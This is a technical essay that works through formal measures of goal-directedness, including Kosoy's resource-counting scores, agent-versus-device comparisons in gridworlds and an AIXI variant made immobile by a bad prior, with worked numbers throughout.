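The simplicity baseline gives a rock a low score because a short program can do everything the rock does. The same reasoning applies to any system that a short program can match, and some short programs are very capable. According to Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k*, chess programs of at most 4,096 bytes play above grandmaster level, and the best two have Elo ratings over 3,000. Since 4,096 bytes is 32,768 bits, g for one of these programs can't exceed 32,768 by more than a constant, whatever goal we ascribe to it. That limit is still far above the rock's limit of 10, but a much shorter program plays even better given enough time.

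### A limit that applies to every system

The shorter program tries everything. Suppose a system has finitely many possible actions and observations, its environment is computable, and the run lasts a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. There are then finitely many policies. A program can list them all, calculate how well each one does on U, and follow the best. With four actions, two possible observations and 100 steps, there are roughly 4^(2^100) policies to try, but this enormous number doesn't make the program any longer. The program only has to contain the goal, the environment, the horizon and a search routine of some fixed length c:

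K(exhaustive search) ≤ K(U) + K(environment) + K(horizon) + c

No system does better on U than the best of all policies. The search program is therefore always among the policies that do at least as well as the system, and its weight in the simplicity baseline limits g:

g ≤ K(U) + K(environment) + K(horizon) + c

Subtracting K(U) gives the limit on the score:

agency score ≤ K(environment) + K(horizon) + c

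The limit doesn't depend on the goal or the system, so a system can't exceed it by becoming more capable. The planning controller in the house had already reached this limit, with 300 bits for the house and 40 for the planning routine.

The limit is lowest when the environment is simple or already known. Suppose a champion chess player faces the best possible opponent, and every program can call the rules without adding to its length, so the environment adds no bits. If a horizon of 100 moves takes 7 bits and the search routine takes 40, the champion can score at most 47, compared with −2 for the rock. Most of the 47 bits are for the search routine, which would take almost no bits in a programming language with search built in.

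Counting the rules of chess in the search program's length would not help the champion. The goal of winning at chess already includes the rules, and the program has to state them only once, so subtracting K(U) removes them. The same applies to AlphaGo's policy network. We put its limit at 399,000 bits after allowing for a program that trains it, but exhaustive search lowers that to about 40 bits plus the horizon.

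Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss the same contrast for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program can find the best strategy given enough computing time, but AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters. They conclude that the training computation produced the information in the network, and that with unlimited computing power the best strategy contains little information.

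A richer environment raises the limit. If the champion's opponent is a particular person, the environment includes that person, whose description might take millions of bits. A player could then get a high score, but mostly for knowing the opponent's habits. ADAM subtracts the bits needed to describe such knowledge, as it did for the controller's model of the house.

### The objection to ADAM

The limit doesn't apply directly to ADAM, which judges a policy by a prior that combines all computable environments. No program can calculate this prior exactly, so no program can search for the policy that does best on it, and AIXI therefore has an infinite ADAM value. But programs can approximate AIXI, and a commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argued that very good approximations would get low values.

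The argument starts with a program that approximates AIXI for a goal U, with its precision set by a number n. The program's length is about c + K(U) + K(n), where c is again the length of the general algorithm. The commenter set n to A(k, k), where A is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out the digits of A(4, 4). Describing A(k, k) takes only about log₂ k bits if c includes the definition of A. If c is 40 and k is 1,000, the program is about 50 bits longer than the shortest description of its goal, but no physical computer could reach its precision.

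ADAM might ascribe some other goal V to this program, so the commenter considered two cases:

- If V is at most 40 bits shorter than U, the program is at most 90 bits longer than V, so the value is at most 90.
- If V is shorter than that, we can give the same algorithm the goal V instead of U. The new program should do at least as well on V, and it is only 50 bits longer than V, so the value is at most 50.

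The second case assumes that aiming at V achieves V at least as well as aiming at U does. The commenter acknowledged that this might fail for some goals and didn't present the argument as a proof. If the argument is right, an almost ideal agent has an ADAM value of at most 90, and squaring k adds only 10.

The computable policies with very high ADAM values presumably contain facts that no short program can compute, such as which very slow programs eventually halt. The commenter thought it would be disappointing if ADAM worked only because of oddities like these.

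Kosoy replied that the point was important and was the reason to regard this form of ADAM as only a toy model. A more realistic version would replace K with a complexity measure that also counts computation.

### Charging for time and memory

Kosoy had already described such a measure when first proposing goal-directed intelligence. It represents a policy as a machine with an internal state. At each step, the machine reads an observation, then produces an action and a new state. A circuit of logic gates performs each step, and a program generates the circuit before the run begins. The measure depends on five quantities.

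| Resource | How we measure it | How it enters the total |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Length of the program | In bits, at a price of 1 |
| Computing time | Number of gates in the circuit | Logarithm |
| Working memory | Circuit depth or bits of internal state, whichever is larger | Directly |
| Precomputation time | Steps the program takes to write the circuit | Logarithm |
| Precomputation space | Memory the program uses | Directly |

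For a neural network, precomputation corresponds to training and the circuit to the trained network. The resource-counting complexity is the sum of the five entries, each multiplied by a weight. Utility functions have a complexity of the same kind, so a goal that takes a long time to evaluate is more complex than one that is easy to check.

Because of the logarithms, trying all 2^n strings of n bits adds about as much complexity as storing the right string in the program. The search takes about 2^n steps, whose logarithm is n, and storing the string makes the program n bits longer. Leonid Levin had earlier combined length and time in the same way. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a guide to the field, defines his measure as program length plus the logarithm of running time, minimised over all programs that produce the object. Unlike K, this measure is computable.

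### A lock that takes 2^50 attempts

Suppose a lock has 50 switches and only one of their 2^50 settings opens it. A test printed on the lock shows whether a setting is right, but the fastest known way to find the right setting is to try them all. The goal of opening the lock, including the test, takes 30 bits to describe, and a circuit of about 1,000 gates can run the test. We count each doubling of time as 1 bit and ignore memory.

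| Item | Length | Circuit size (log₂) | Precomputation time (log₂) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: open the lock | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Policy that finds the setting by trying them all | 40 | 6 | 60 | 106 |
| Policy with the setting stored in its program | 60 | 6 | 6 | 72 |

The goal pays 10 bits twice because writing out a circuit takes at least as many steps as the circuit has gates.

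If only program length counts, the shortest program that opens the lock tries every setting. It is 40 bits long, so the score for opening the lock is at most 40 − 30 = 10. With 500 switches, the search program is barely longer, so the score stays at about 10 even though the lock is far harder to open.

When time counts too, storing the setting becomes the policy that takes the fewest bits, and the score can reach 72 − 50 = 22. With 500 switches, the stored setting takes 528 bits and the search takes 559. Both figures are high, so the score rises to 528 − 50 = 478.

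The score now depends on how much harder it is to achieve the goal than to check it. Suppose someone found a 60-bit program that opened the 500-switch lock after 1,000 steps. The minimum for opening it would then be 60 + 9 + 10 = 79 bits, and nobody could score more than 29 for doing so. A high score therefore requires a goal that no short, fast program achieves. Finding such a program for a problem that looked hard lowers the score of everyone who solves it.

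A machine whose manufacturer stored the right setting gets the same score as one that searched for it, because both have the same policy. Stored answers stop working if the lock displays a new test every day. The circuit then has to do the search itself. That takes about 2^60 gates, and writing them out takes at least as many steps. The policy's complexity is then 40 + 60 + 60 = 160 bits, and the score can reach 110.

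### Do rocks and thermostats still score near zero?

A circuit that always outputs "stay" needs about one gate, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The rock's policy therefore still takes about 10 bits, and the goal of staying put takes at least 12, so the score is at most −2.

Comparing the thermostat's two numbers might take 32 gates. That adds 5 bits for the circuit and 5 for writing it out, which brings the rule's total from 25 bits to 35. But checking how close the temperature is to the setting takes at least as much computation, so the goal's total is at least 37 bits and the score is still at most −2. Penalizing time more heavily increases both totals, so the thermostat still doesn't count as an agent.

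The exact-imitation utility doesn't benefit either. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether counting running time would rule out such contrived goals. To find the rewarded action, a planner has to run the original policy once for each available action. With four actions this takes four times as long, which adds only 2 bits, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that counting time doesn't remove their impossibility result. Under Kosoy's score, the contrived goal still fails because it is at least as complex as the policy it imitates.

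### What if only devices pay for time?

A limit similar to the exhaustive-search limit applies when we compare agents with devices. We can describe any agent as a device by combining its goal with an interpreter, a program that works out what an agent with that goal would do. Orseau and colleagues point out that this device description is longer than the agent description by at most the length of the interpreter. If only length counts, a 40-bit interpreter therefore limits the odds in favour of an agent to 2^40 to 1, however capable the system is and however long we watch it.

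One way to weaken this limit is to use a speed prior for devices, which makes slow programs less probable. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) defines a version that gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ)/t, where ℓ is the program's length in bits and t is its running time. Doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program.

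Orseau and colleagues noticed that penalizing devices but not agents for computing time creates the opposite problem, because everything may then look like an agent. Their model doesn't count the computation an agent needs to work out its best actions, so rewriting a device as an agent avoids the penalty.

Suppose the rock's rule takes one operation per step. Over 100 steps, its device description has a weight of 2^(−10)/100, while the 12-bit goal "stay put" has a weight of 2^(−12). The odds are 25 to 1 that the rock is an agent. With 32 operations per step, the odds for the thermostat are 800 to 1.

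To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the goal's length twice, for example by weighting a goal of length ℓ(u) by 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)). The 12-bit goal then counts as 24 bits, and the odds in favour of a device are about 164 to 1 for the rock and about 168,000 to 1 for the thermostat.

However, the extra penalty is fixed, while the device's running time keeps growing. If the agent never makes mistakes, the rock's two descriptions have equal weight after 2^14 steps. A rock observed once a second would start to count as an agent after about four and a half hours. Doubling the penalty also counts against systems with detailed goals. The thermostat's weekly schedule would no longer cancel out, so it would add 1,169 bits to the penalty on the agent description.

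Penalizing agents' planning time would not solve the problem, because the limit would return. An agent and a device that simulates it would do nearly the same computation, so their penalties would again differ by little more than the penalty for the interpreter. Kosoy's measure avoids both problems by penalizing the policy for the computation needed to find good actions, and the goal only for the computation needed to evaluate them.

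### What the prices leave open

Kosoy fixes the weight on program length at 1 but leaves the other four weights open. Levin's universal search gives a reason to add 1 bit for each doubling of running time. The search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of length l a share of 2^(−l) of the computing time, so it needs roughly 2^l times the program's own running time to get an answer from that program. One more bit of length therefore delays the answer as much as doubling the running time does. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) uses the same sum of length and log time in its account of task difficulty.

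Even with this penalty, exhaustive search sets a low limit for chess. If each of 100 moves offers about 32 choices, there are 2^500 lines of play. A circuit that searches them all adds 500 bits for its size and another 500 for writing it out, which raises the champion's limit from 47 bits to about 1,047. But a 4,096-byte chess program counts as more than 32,768 bits, even though it runs on an ordinary computer and the exhaustive search could never finish.

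The small program would have the lower total in bits only if each doubling of time added at least 36 bits, assuming the program needs 2^40 gates. Real chess programs would then set the limit, and stronger play could earn a higher score. In *surprising leader at tcec swiss 8 after four rounds* (2025), Chessdom put programs of this size at over 3,100 Elo and Stockfish, a leading full-size engine, at over 3,700. A player rated 600 points lower can expect to score about 3%, so matching Stockfish would take a program with a higher total. But the theory gives no reason to add 36 bits per doubling rather than 1.

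How we count precomputation can matter as much. If it added no bits, a program could search for the lock's setting in advance. The policy would then take 40 + 6 = 46 bits and the goal 30 + 10 = 40, so the score would fall from 22 to 6. For the lock with a new test every day, the score would fall from 110 to 60 and no further, because the circuit's search would still count. Whether to count precomputation depends on whether we want to credit a system for work done during its training or design.

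Choosing a penalty for memory is harder because it grows in proportion to the amount of memory, not its logarithm. If each bit of memory adds 1 bit to the penalty, a policy that has to remember a million bits of its past has a million bits added, while one that needs a million gates has only 20 added for their number. Kosoy has found that ad hoc limits on computing resources don't work well with general programming languages, and hopes to replace them with a "frugal" language, rich enough to describe the world but restricted enough to make planning feasible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists several starting points for such a language but doesn't select one.

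## What happened when the agent-or-device comparison was run on simple moving systems?

So far, we have compared agents and devices using assumed description lengths. Orseau and colleagues also ran the comparison on actual movements, in a simulated world small enough for them to calculate both the agent and device sides. The world is a gridworld, a board of squares with some walls. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right one square at a time, and stays where it is if it runs into a wall. Four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta, are at fixed positions. The comparison tests whether the triangle's path looks more like an attempt to reach a balloon or a set of reflexes.

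### How each description predicts the next move

A device's next move in this experiment depends only on its last move and the kind of square ahead of it in that direction. That square can be a wall, empty or one of the four balloons. Six kinds of square and four possible last moves make 24 contexts, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, rules that assign one fixed move to each context.

The method doesn't look for the single best rule. It uses a mixture, which is a weighted average of the predictions of all devices, including those that sometimes deviate from their rule. This average turns out to be simple. If a context has come up n times and a certain move has followed k times, the mixture gives that move a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) the next time. For a device that always turns left at a wall, the probability of a left turn is 1/4 at the first wall, 2/5 at the second and 3/6 at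 the third. Multiplying these probabilities along the whole path gives

P(path | device) = product over contexts of 3! × n↑! × n↓! × n←! × n→! / (n + 3)!

where n is now the total number of visits to a context, and n↑, n↓, n← and n→ count the moves that followed.

An agent has one of the balloons as its goal. For each balloon, the method works out the best moves from every square. The agent chooses one of them with probability 1 − ε and makes some other move with probability ε. Since nobody knows ε in advance, the method averages over all values from 0 to 1:

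P(path | goal) = [product over best moves of 1/b] × [product over other moves of 1/(4 − b)] × 1/((T + 1) × C(T, T⁺))

Here T is the number of moves, T⁺ is how many of them were best moves, b is the number of moves that tied for best at that step, and C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ moves out of T. Averaging over the four balloons gives P(path | agent). With even odds at the start, as before, the posterior is

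P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

The agent mixture has only one error rate to estimate, and every move provides evidence about it. It therefore does well on paths that look varied but lead efficiently to a balloon. The device mixture has to learn from scratch in each new context, so it does well on paths that keep returning to a few contexts.

### The results

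Orseau and colleagues score each mixture by its negative log likelihood in nats, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the mixture gives to the path, so lower is better. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and a one-nat lead multiplies the odds in favor of the leading mixture by about 2.7.

| Path | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 300 million to 1 for device |
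| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 900 to 1 for agent |
| 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 100 billion to 1 for device |
| Switching goals, with a switching model | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Switching goals, without a switching model | 64.49 | 92.14 | 1 trillion to 1 for device |
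| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

The odds for the wall-follower come from the two likelihoods, which differ by 25.46 nats. The paper's posterior entry of 17.24 doesn't match that difference, but it would still favour the device by about 30 million to 1.

The device mixture predicts circling easily because a tight circle involves only four contexts. Six visits to each, always followed by the same move, give a log loss of 4 × ln 84 = 17.7 nats, close to the reported figure. None of the balloons explains the circling. The agent mixture predicts this path worse than uniform random guessing, which would give a loss of 25 × ln 4 = 34.7 nats.

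The device mixture also does fairly well on the direct route to the magenta balloon, since a path with few turns is nearly a reflex. The agent mixture does better because it has very little to estimate. For a perfect run of 19 moves, 10 of them with two equally good options, its total would be ln 20 for the error rate, plus 10 × ln 2 for the ties, plus ln 4 for the choice of balloon. This comes to 11.31 nats, which matches the reported figure, although other combinations would too.

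The method still classifies the detour to the blue balloon as an agent's path, despite about 15 mistakes in 66 moves. The detour takes 30 extra steps, and a wrong move usually wastes two, one to make it and one to undo it. Allowing for 15 mistakes at unknown points adds a penalty of about 37 nats to the agent explanation, yet the result favors an agent by a wider margin than for the direct route. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the inefficiency. A longer path also provides more evidence.

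### Changing goals midway

In the switching example, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the agent has to keep the same goal throughout, half of this path looks like a series of mistakes, and the comparison favors the device description by 27.7 nats. With the same path and devices, but an agent that can change its goal, the comparison favors the agent description by 34.2 nats.

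The switching model gives an agent a probability of 1/(t + 1) of changing its goal at step t. It uses 50 fixed values of ε because the formula for averaging over ε doesn't combine well with switching. Each change of goal adds about ln(t + 1) + ln 4 nats to the description length, or 4.4 nats at step 20, which limits how much an agent with changeable goals can explain. Describing a random move takes 1.4 nats, so at step 20 even a new goal that predicts every move perfectly has to last at least four moves to be worth adding.

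The model couldn't immediately identify the triangle's destination after the turn. It identified the green balloon only once the triangle had passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

### Random moves

Neither the device nor the agent description fits the random path, although the posterior for a device is 0.92. The published counts cover 99 moves, and choosing uniformly among four moves gives a negative log-likelihood of 99 × ln 4 = 137.2 nats. That is 4.4 nats lower than the device mixture's and 6.9 lower than the agent mixture's. If we added "moves at random" as a third description with equal weight, its posterior would be about 0.99 and the device's about 0.01.

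Both mixtures contain something close to a random mover. An agent with one best move at each step is completely random when ε is 0.75, and one with two best moves is random when ε is 0.5. The best-fitting value here was around 0.6. The 12 to 1 odds therefore reflect how much worse each mixture fits because it also allows for more orderly behaviour. The posterior only compares the two descriptions with each other, and both may be bad.

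### Does the wall-follower want to avoid walls?

The wall-follower goes straight until there is a wall in front of it, then turns. Orseau and colleagues remark that it seems to lose its agency once we describe it by this simple rule, though one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls. Their calculation doesn't test this remark, because the only goals it considers are balloons.

We can test it by adding the goal. Suppose the triangle goes once around a room in 30 moves, 26 along the walls and 4 to turn at the corners. The device mixture's total is 24.0 nats over eight contexts, four of which occur once and the others six or seven times each.

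The wall-following triangle does not qualify as an agent under either reading of the goal "avoid walls". If the goal means never bumping into a wall, the triangle achieves it perfectly, but the goal does little to predict its next move, because three moves are equally good beside a wall and two are equally good in a corner. These ties add 26 × ln 3 + 4 × ln 2 = 31.3 nats. With 3.4 for the error rate and 1.6 for choosing among five goals, the total is 36.4, which is better than chance (41.6) but 12 nats worse than the device. If the goal means staying as far from walls as possible, the triangle is bad at it, since it could walk to the middle of the room.

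A more contrived goal, "go straight unless there is a wall ahead, then turn", beats the device by 19 nats. It leaves only one good move at each step, so describing the path takes only 3.4 + 1.6 = 5.0 nats. This goal is the exact-imitation utility again, and it wins because all the goals on the list have equal weight, however much detail they contain.

We can make the comparison fairer by allowing all 4^24 rules as possible goals, not just this one. Specifying the right move in eight contexts then takes 8 × ln 4 = 11.1 nats, which brings the total to about 14.5 nats. The agent description is still 9.5 nats shorter, but only because it has a single error rate while the device mixture estimates each context separately. If devices also had a single error rate, the two descriptions would be about the same length, as they were for the thermostat.

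### Hand-made paths and a short list of goals

The experimenters could steer the triangle through any sequence of moves, and they reported one path of each kind. There is no fact about what the triangle was really trying to do that we could check the results against. The experiment shows that the formulas can separate paths that look purposeful from paths that look mechanical, at least when the right goal is on the list.

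The list of candidate goals affects the result even for the direct route to the magenta balloon. The experiment gave the four balloons equal weight instead of weighting goals by simplicity, so specifying the right one took only 1.4 nats. With 400 equally likely target squares, it would take 6.0 nats, and the odds in favour of an agent would fall from about 900 to 1 to roughly 9 to 1 for the same path.

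When the balloons are fixed in place, we also can't tell whether a system wants the magenta balloon or wants to be on its square. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises this problem for a mouse that goes to a piece of cheese. The mouse may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a formal measure has to specify which of these counts as the goal.

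Orseau and colleagues did not compare their results with human judgements, though they thought the comparison would be informative. Psychologists have since studied related questions. In *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, Ullman and Bass report two studies, with 4,528 participants, on how people notice that someone else is acting automatically. In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) showed 598 people pairs of maze-solving agents along with their programs. People preferred shorter programs and programs that would solve more mazes, even when the agents performed equally well in the maze they saw. Participants judged which program was better rather than which had a goal, but their answers suggest that people care about more than the path an agent takes.

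### A later run with more possible goals

Orseau ran the comparison again for Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which studies AI systems that remain capable in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. They trained one system on a video game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the system generally ignored it and still ran right. To distinguish this failure from incompetence, they required that the agent mixture predict the behaviour better than the device mixture did.

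The new test used a 20-by-20 grid, and fixed rules generated the paths. The possible goals were every accessible square and the intended goal, wherever it was. Each device now had a single error rate.

| Policy | Device | Agent | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 20.8 | 5.7 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 30 | 14.1 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one route and moves randomly elsewhere | 69 | 72 | 0.0674 |
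| Finds the goal wherever it is | 30.5 | 10.5 | 0.9999 |

This is a better test than the original because the list of goals is much longer and nobody drew the paths by hand. Moving the goal also separates "go to the goal" from "go to this square". But the one policy classified as a device moves at random for 50 steps unless it finds its memorised route, and 50 random moves account for 69.3 nats. So the device mixture again seems to be favoured mainly because it fits less badly than the agent mixture. The table contains no orderly device such as the wall-follower.

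Langosco and colleagues did not calculate the mixtures for their video-game systems. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

### Richer devices

A device whose next move depends only on the square ahead and its last move is a weak competitor. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger class of programs. Its system, ROTE, uses a language model to write short Python programs that could explain a player's moves, then weights the programs by how well they fit those moves. As in the original experiment, each program can err with probability ε.

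Researchers tested ROTE, which predicts behaviour by looking for scripts, in a gridworld with coloured blocks. They used ten scripted behaviours, ranging from patrolling to searching for all the green blocks. ROTE predicted the next moves better than a method that infers beliefs and goals and then works out what the player would do. It also did better when people played, but the researchers had asked them to act out the same ten scripts, which favours ROTE. Human predictors were better than ROTE at some behaviours, including a clockwise patrol.

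The players could still have had goals even though ROTE succeeded. A Python program can contain both a goal and a planner, and some of the scripts used a standard route-finding algorithm to reach their targets. This is the interpreter problem again. The original experiment avoided it only because its devices were too simple to plan.

### Comparisons without devices

Other researchers have dropped the device description. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the language model GPT-OSS-20B's moves in gridworlds with the best possible ones. In one test, the grid contained a useless key. The model reached its goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

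If reaching the goal square were the only goal on the list, the agent formula would treat these moves as random errors. Adding "get the key" might explain them, but so might a reflex to step towards keys, and comparing the moves with perfect play can't distinguish the two. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough, partly because a system may fail through lack of ability rather than lack of a goal, so they also examined the model's internal activity. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes a similar point using an excellent poker player who loses through bad luck. Bad luck is less of a problem for the agent-or-device comparison, because it scores the player's moves and not the result.

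*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal's predictions with chance. If a mouse with two options goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the goal predicts its choice 0.19 nats better than chance. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the advantage is 0.69 nats. The measure is zero for a mouse that moves at random, so it avoids the misleading result for the random path. But the measure cannot show that a reflex explains a path better than a goal does.

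Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, criticise the original experiment for using only small gridworlds. They ask how much more likely a policy is to arise from choosing a random goal and pursuing it well than from choosing a policy at random, and they train a classifier to estimate this ratio. Their method is easier to compute, but it compares agents with random policies instead of devices, so it gives no extra weight to simple reflexes as a non-agent explanation. In their tests on artificial worlds with ten states, the most informative feature was whether a policy stayed where it was, and the classifier rated policies that did so as less goal-directed.

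## Can the criteria tell an idle agent from a rock?

Systems can be idle for different reasons. Suppose the four systems below all stay where they are for 100 steps.

| System | Why it stays still | What would make it move |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | It has no goal | Only an outside force |
| Tidying robot | All the balls are already in the box | Someone scatters the balls |
| Guard | No alarm has sounded | An alarm |
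| Fearful agent | It expects any movement to end in disaster | Staying becomes about as bad as the disaster |

All four produce the same record, "stay" 100 times, so a criterion that uses only this record must give all four the same verdict. Kosoy's formulas apply to whole policies, and they can tell the four apart because the guard's policy includes a response to an alarm.

### The guard and the robot

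Suppose a description of the guard's building takes 200 bits, a planning routine 40 and the goal of keeping intruders out 30, for a total of 270. The policy "always stay" takes only 10 bits, but it fails when the alarm sounds. If no policy shorter than 270 bits protects the building as well, the guard's score under the simplicity baseline can reach 240, compared with −2 for the rock. ADAM also subtracts the 200 bits for the building, which leaves 40.

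The guard can score higher than the rock even if an alarm is very unlikely. The formula counts only policies that do at least as well as the guard's, and "always stay" does slightly worse if there is even a one-in-a-million chance of an alarm. But if the modeller considers only the quiet night that actually took place, "always stay" does just as well, and the guard scores no higher than the rock. So reducing the assumed chance of an alarm from one in a million to zero can lower the guard's score by more than 200 bits.

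Being ready to respond isn't enough for a high score. A smoke detector also waits for a signal, but its rule might take 20 bits to describe and its goal 22, so it scores about −2, like the thermostat.

The tidying robot is harder to classify, because a goal that is already met doesn't by itself explain why a system stays still. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* defines a goal as an event that the agent tries to bring about at least once. After it has happened, every action is equally good, so resting is no better than spinning in circles. An ideal agent that isn't certain it has succeeded should act as if it had failed, because its actions matter only if it has. If the robot is 90% sure that all the balls are in the box, it should keep looking under the sofa as long as looking has no downside.

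To explain why the robot stays still, we have to add something to its goal, such as saving battery power. Staying is then the best action in a tidy room, but "always stay" does equally well there, so the robot still scores no more than the rock. It can score higher if untidy rooms are also possible, because "always stay" would leave the balls on the floor.

### One hundred steps of stillness

The agent-or-device comparison sees only the record. In the original gridworld, the triangle could stand still only by pushing against a wall, so we add "stay" as a fifth action. We also assume that all 100 steps belong to the same context. With five actions, the device mixture gives the record a probability of

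4! × 100! / 104! = 24 / (101 × 102 × 103 × 104)

This is about 1 in 4.6 million, or 15.3 nats.

The agent mixture depends on the list of goals. If we add "remain here" to the four balloons and give all five goals equal weight, the new goal predicts every step. The probability is then its weight of 1/5 times the 1/101 for the unknown error rate, which is 1/505, or 6.2 nats. The odds are about 9,100 to 1 that the idle system is an agent.

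If the balloons are the only goals and each balloon has one best move at every step, staying is always a mistake. The four wrong actions split the probability of an error equally, so each step contributes ln 4 nats. The total is 100 × ln 4 + ln 101 = 143.2 nats, which makes the system a device by a wide margin.

| Assumptions | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons only | 15.3 | 143.2 | 10^55 to 1 for device |
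| Balloons and "remain here" | 15.3 | 6.2 | 9,100 to 1 for agent |
| The same goals, universal device prior | 6.9 | 6.2 | 2 to 1 for agent |
| The same goals, one error rate per device | 6.2 | 6.2 | Even |

When "remain here" is on the list, watching the system for longer makes it look more like an agent. After T steps, the odds in favour of an agent are (T + 2)(T + 3)(T + 4)/120, which is even after two steps and about 8.4 million to 1 after 1,000. The odds grow because the device mixture has to estimate the probabilities of five actions, and the agent mixture only one error rate. The agent description therefore fits the rock better, even though a reflex could explain everything in the record.

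A universal device prior, which weights every computable device by its simplicity, removes most of this advantage. "Always stay" takes 10 bits, or 6.9 nats, however long the record is. Other programs that keep still for 100 steps also add to the device's probability, and if they doubled that probability, the device and agent explanations would be almost exactly tied. If we also weighted goals by simplicity, "remain here" would take 12 bits instead of being a one-in-five choice, and the odds would become about 400 to 1 in favor of a device.

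Giving each device a single error rate, as in the later run by Langosco and colleagues, produces an exact tie, because the device side then specifies one of five actions for the context and the agent side specifies one of five goals. The two numbers match by coincidence, but the tie shows how little the record itself affects the verdict.

Whether the idle triangle counts as an agent also depends on the reward rule. Orseau and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching a balloon and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the triangle is already on the magenta balloon. If it keeps receiving the reward while it stays there, staying is the best action, and the original four goals are enough to make it an agent, at 1/4 × 1/101, or 6.0 nats. If it receives the reward only once, all five actions are equally good afterwards, and the idle triangle is a device again.

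### An agent that is afraid to move

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, considers simpler environments more likely, and what counts as simple depends on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that a badly chosen language can make AIXI repeat a single action instead of exploring its surroundings.

Their construction starts with any computable policy, such as "always stay". They define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but sends it to "hell", where the reward is always 0, the first time it deviates. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and AIXI's ordinary beliefs a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. Both predict the same observations while the agent follows the policy, so nothing it sees during that time can change their relative weights.

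If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that moving leads to hell. Even if its ordinary beliefs assign a perfect reward to moving, the expected reward from moving is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The agent therefore stays whenever it expects more than 0.01 from staying. It can learn the exact value of staying but never what would happen if it moved.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a simulation of this kind. The agent starts in the corner of a gridworld and believes that the neighbouring squares are probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per step for ever. If it waits, it loses only 1 point per step. It stays in the corner for the whole run and never collects a positive reward, although the grid contains no traps.

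The agent-or-device comparison could account for this fear by including a map with traps alongside the true map. If each map has a weight of 1/2 and staying is the only best action on the trapped map, all four balloon goals predict that the agent stays still. The agent mixture's total is then ln 202 = 5.3 nats, and the odds are about 23,000 to 1 for an agent. But we couldn't tell which balloon the agent wanted, because the fear makes it behave the same way for all of them.

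### Why Kosoy's measures give the fearful agent a low score

If the agent would stay still in every situation, its policy takes 10 bits to describe. Under the simplicity baseline, this limits g no matter what goal or beliefs we ascribe to the agent. ADAM also subtracts a penalty for unusual beliefs, as does Kosoy's earlier definition of goal-directed intelligence.

In the earlier definition, the penalty is the relative entropy between an ordinary simplicity prior and the agent's prior. With ε at 0.01, the agent's ordinary beliefs keep a weight of about 1 in 101, so the penalty is at most log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits. If the goal of collecting rewards takes 12 bits, the explanation that the agent stays still out of fear scores about 10 − 12 − 6.7 = −8.7. The explanation that it wants to stay put scores higher, at −2, without assuming any fear.

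This penalty measures how sure the agent is of its fear, but not how complicated the fear is. Suppose a four-sided die picks 100 actions, and we ascribe to the system a 99% belief that any other sequence leads to hell. If its ordinary prospects are good enough, only policies that repeat the sequence do as well under those beliefs, and they take about 200 bits to describe. The goal still takes 12 bits and the penalty is still 6.7, so the die-driven system would score about 181. The earlier definition therefore seems to allow the kind of contrived explanation that the penalty was meant to exclude.

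ADAM appears to close this gap because it subtracts the full description of the beliefs. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the language that produces the fear contains the policy the agent is afraid to abandon. The 200 bits for the die's sequence therefore appear in both terms and cancel. For the agent that always stays, the fear takes 10 bits for the policy and perhaps 5 for ε, so the explanation scores 10 − 12 − 15 = −17.

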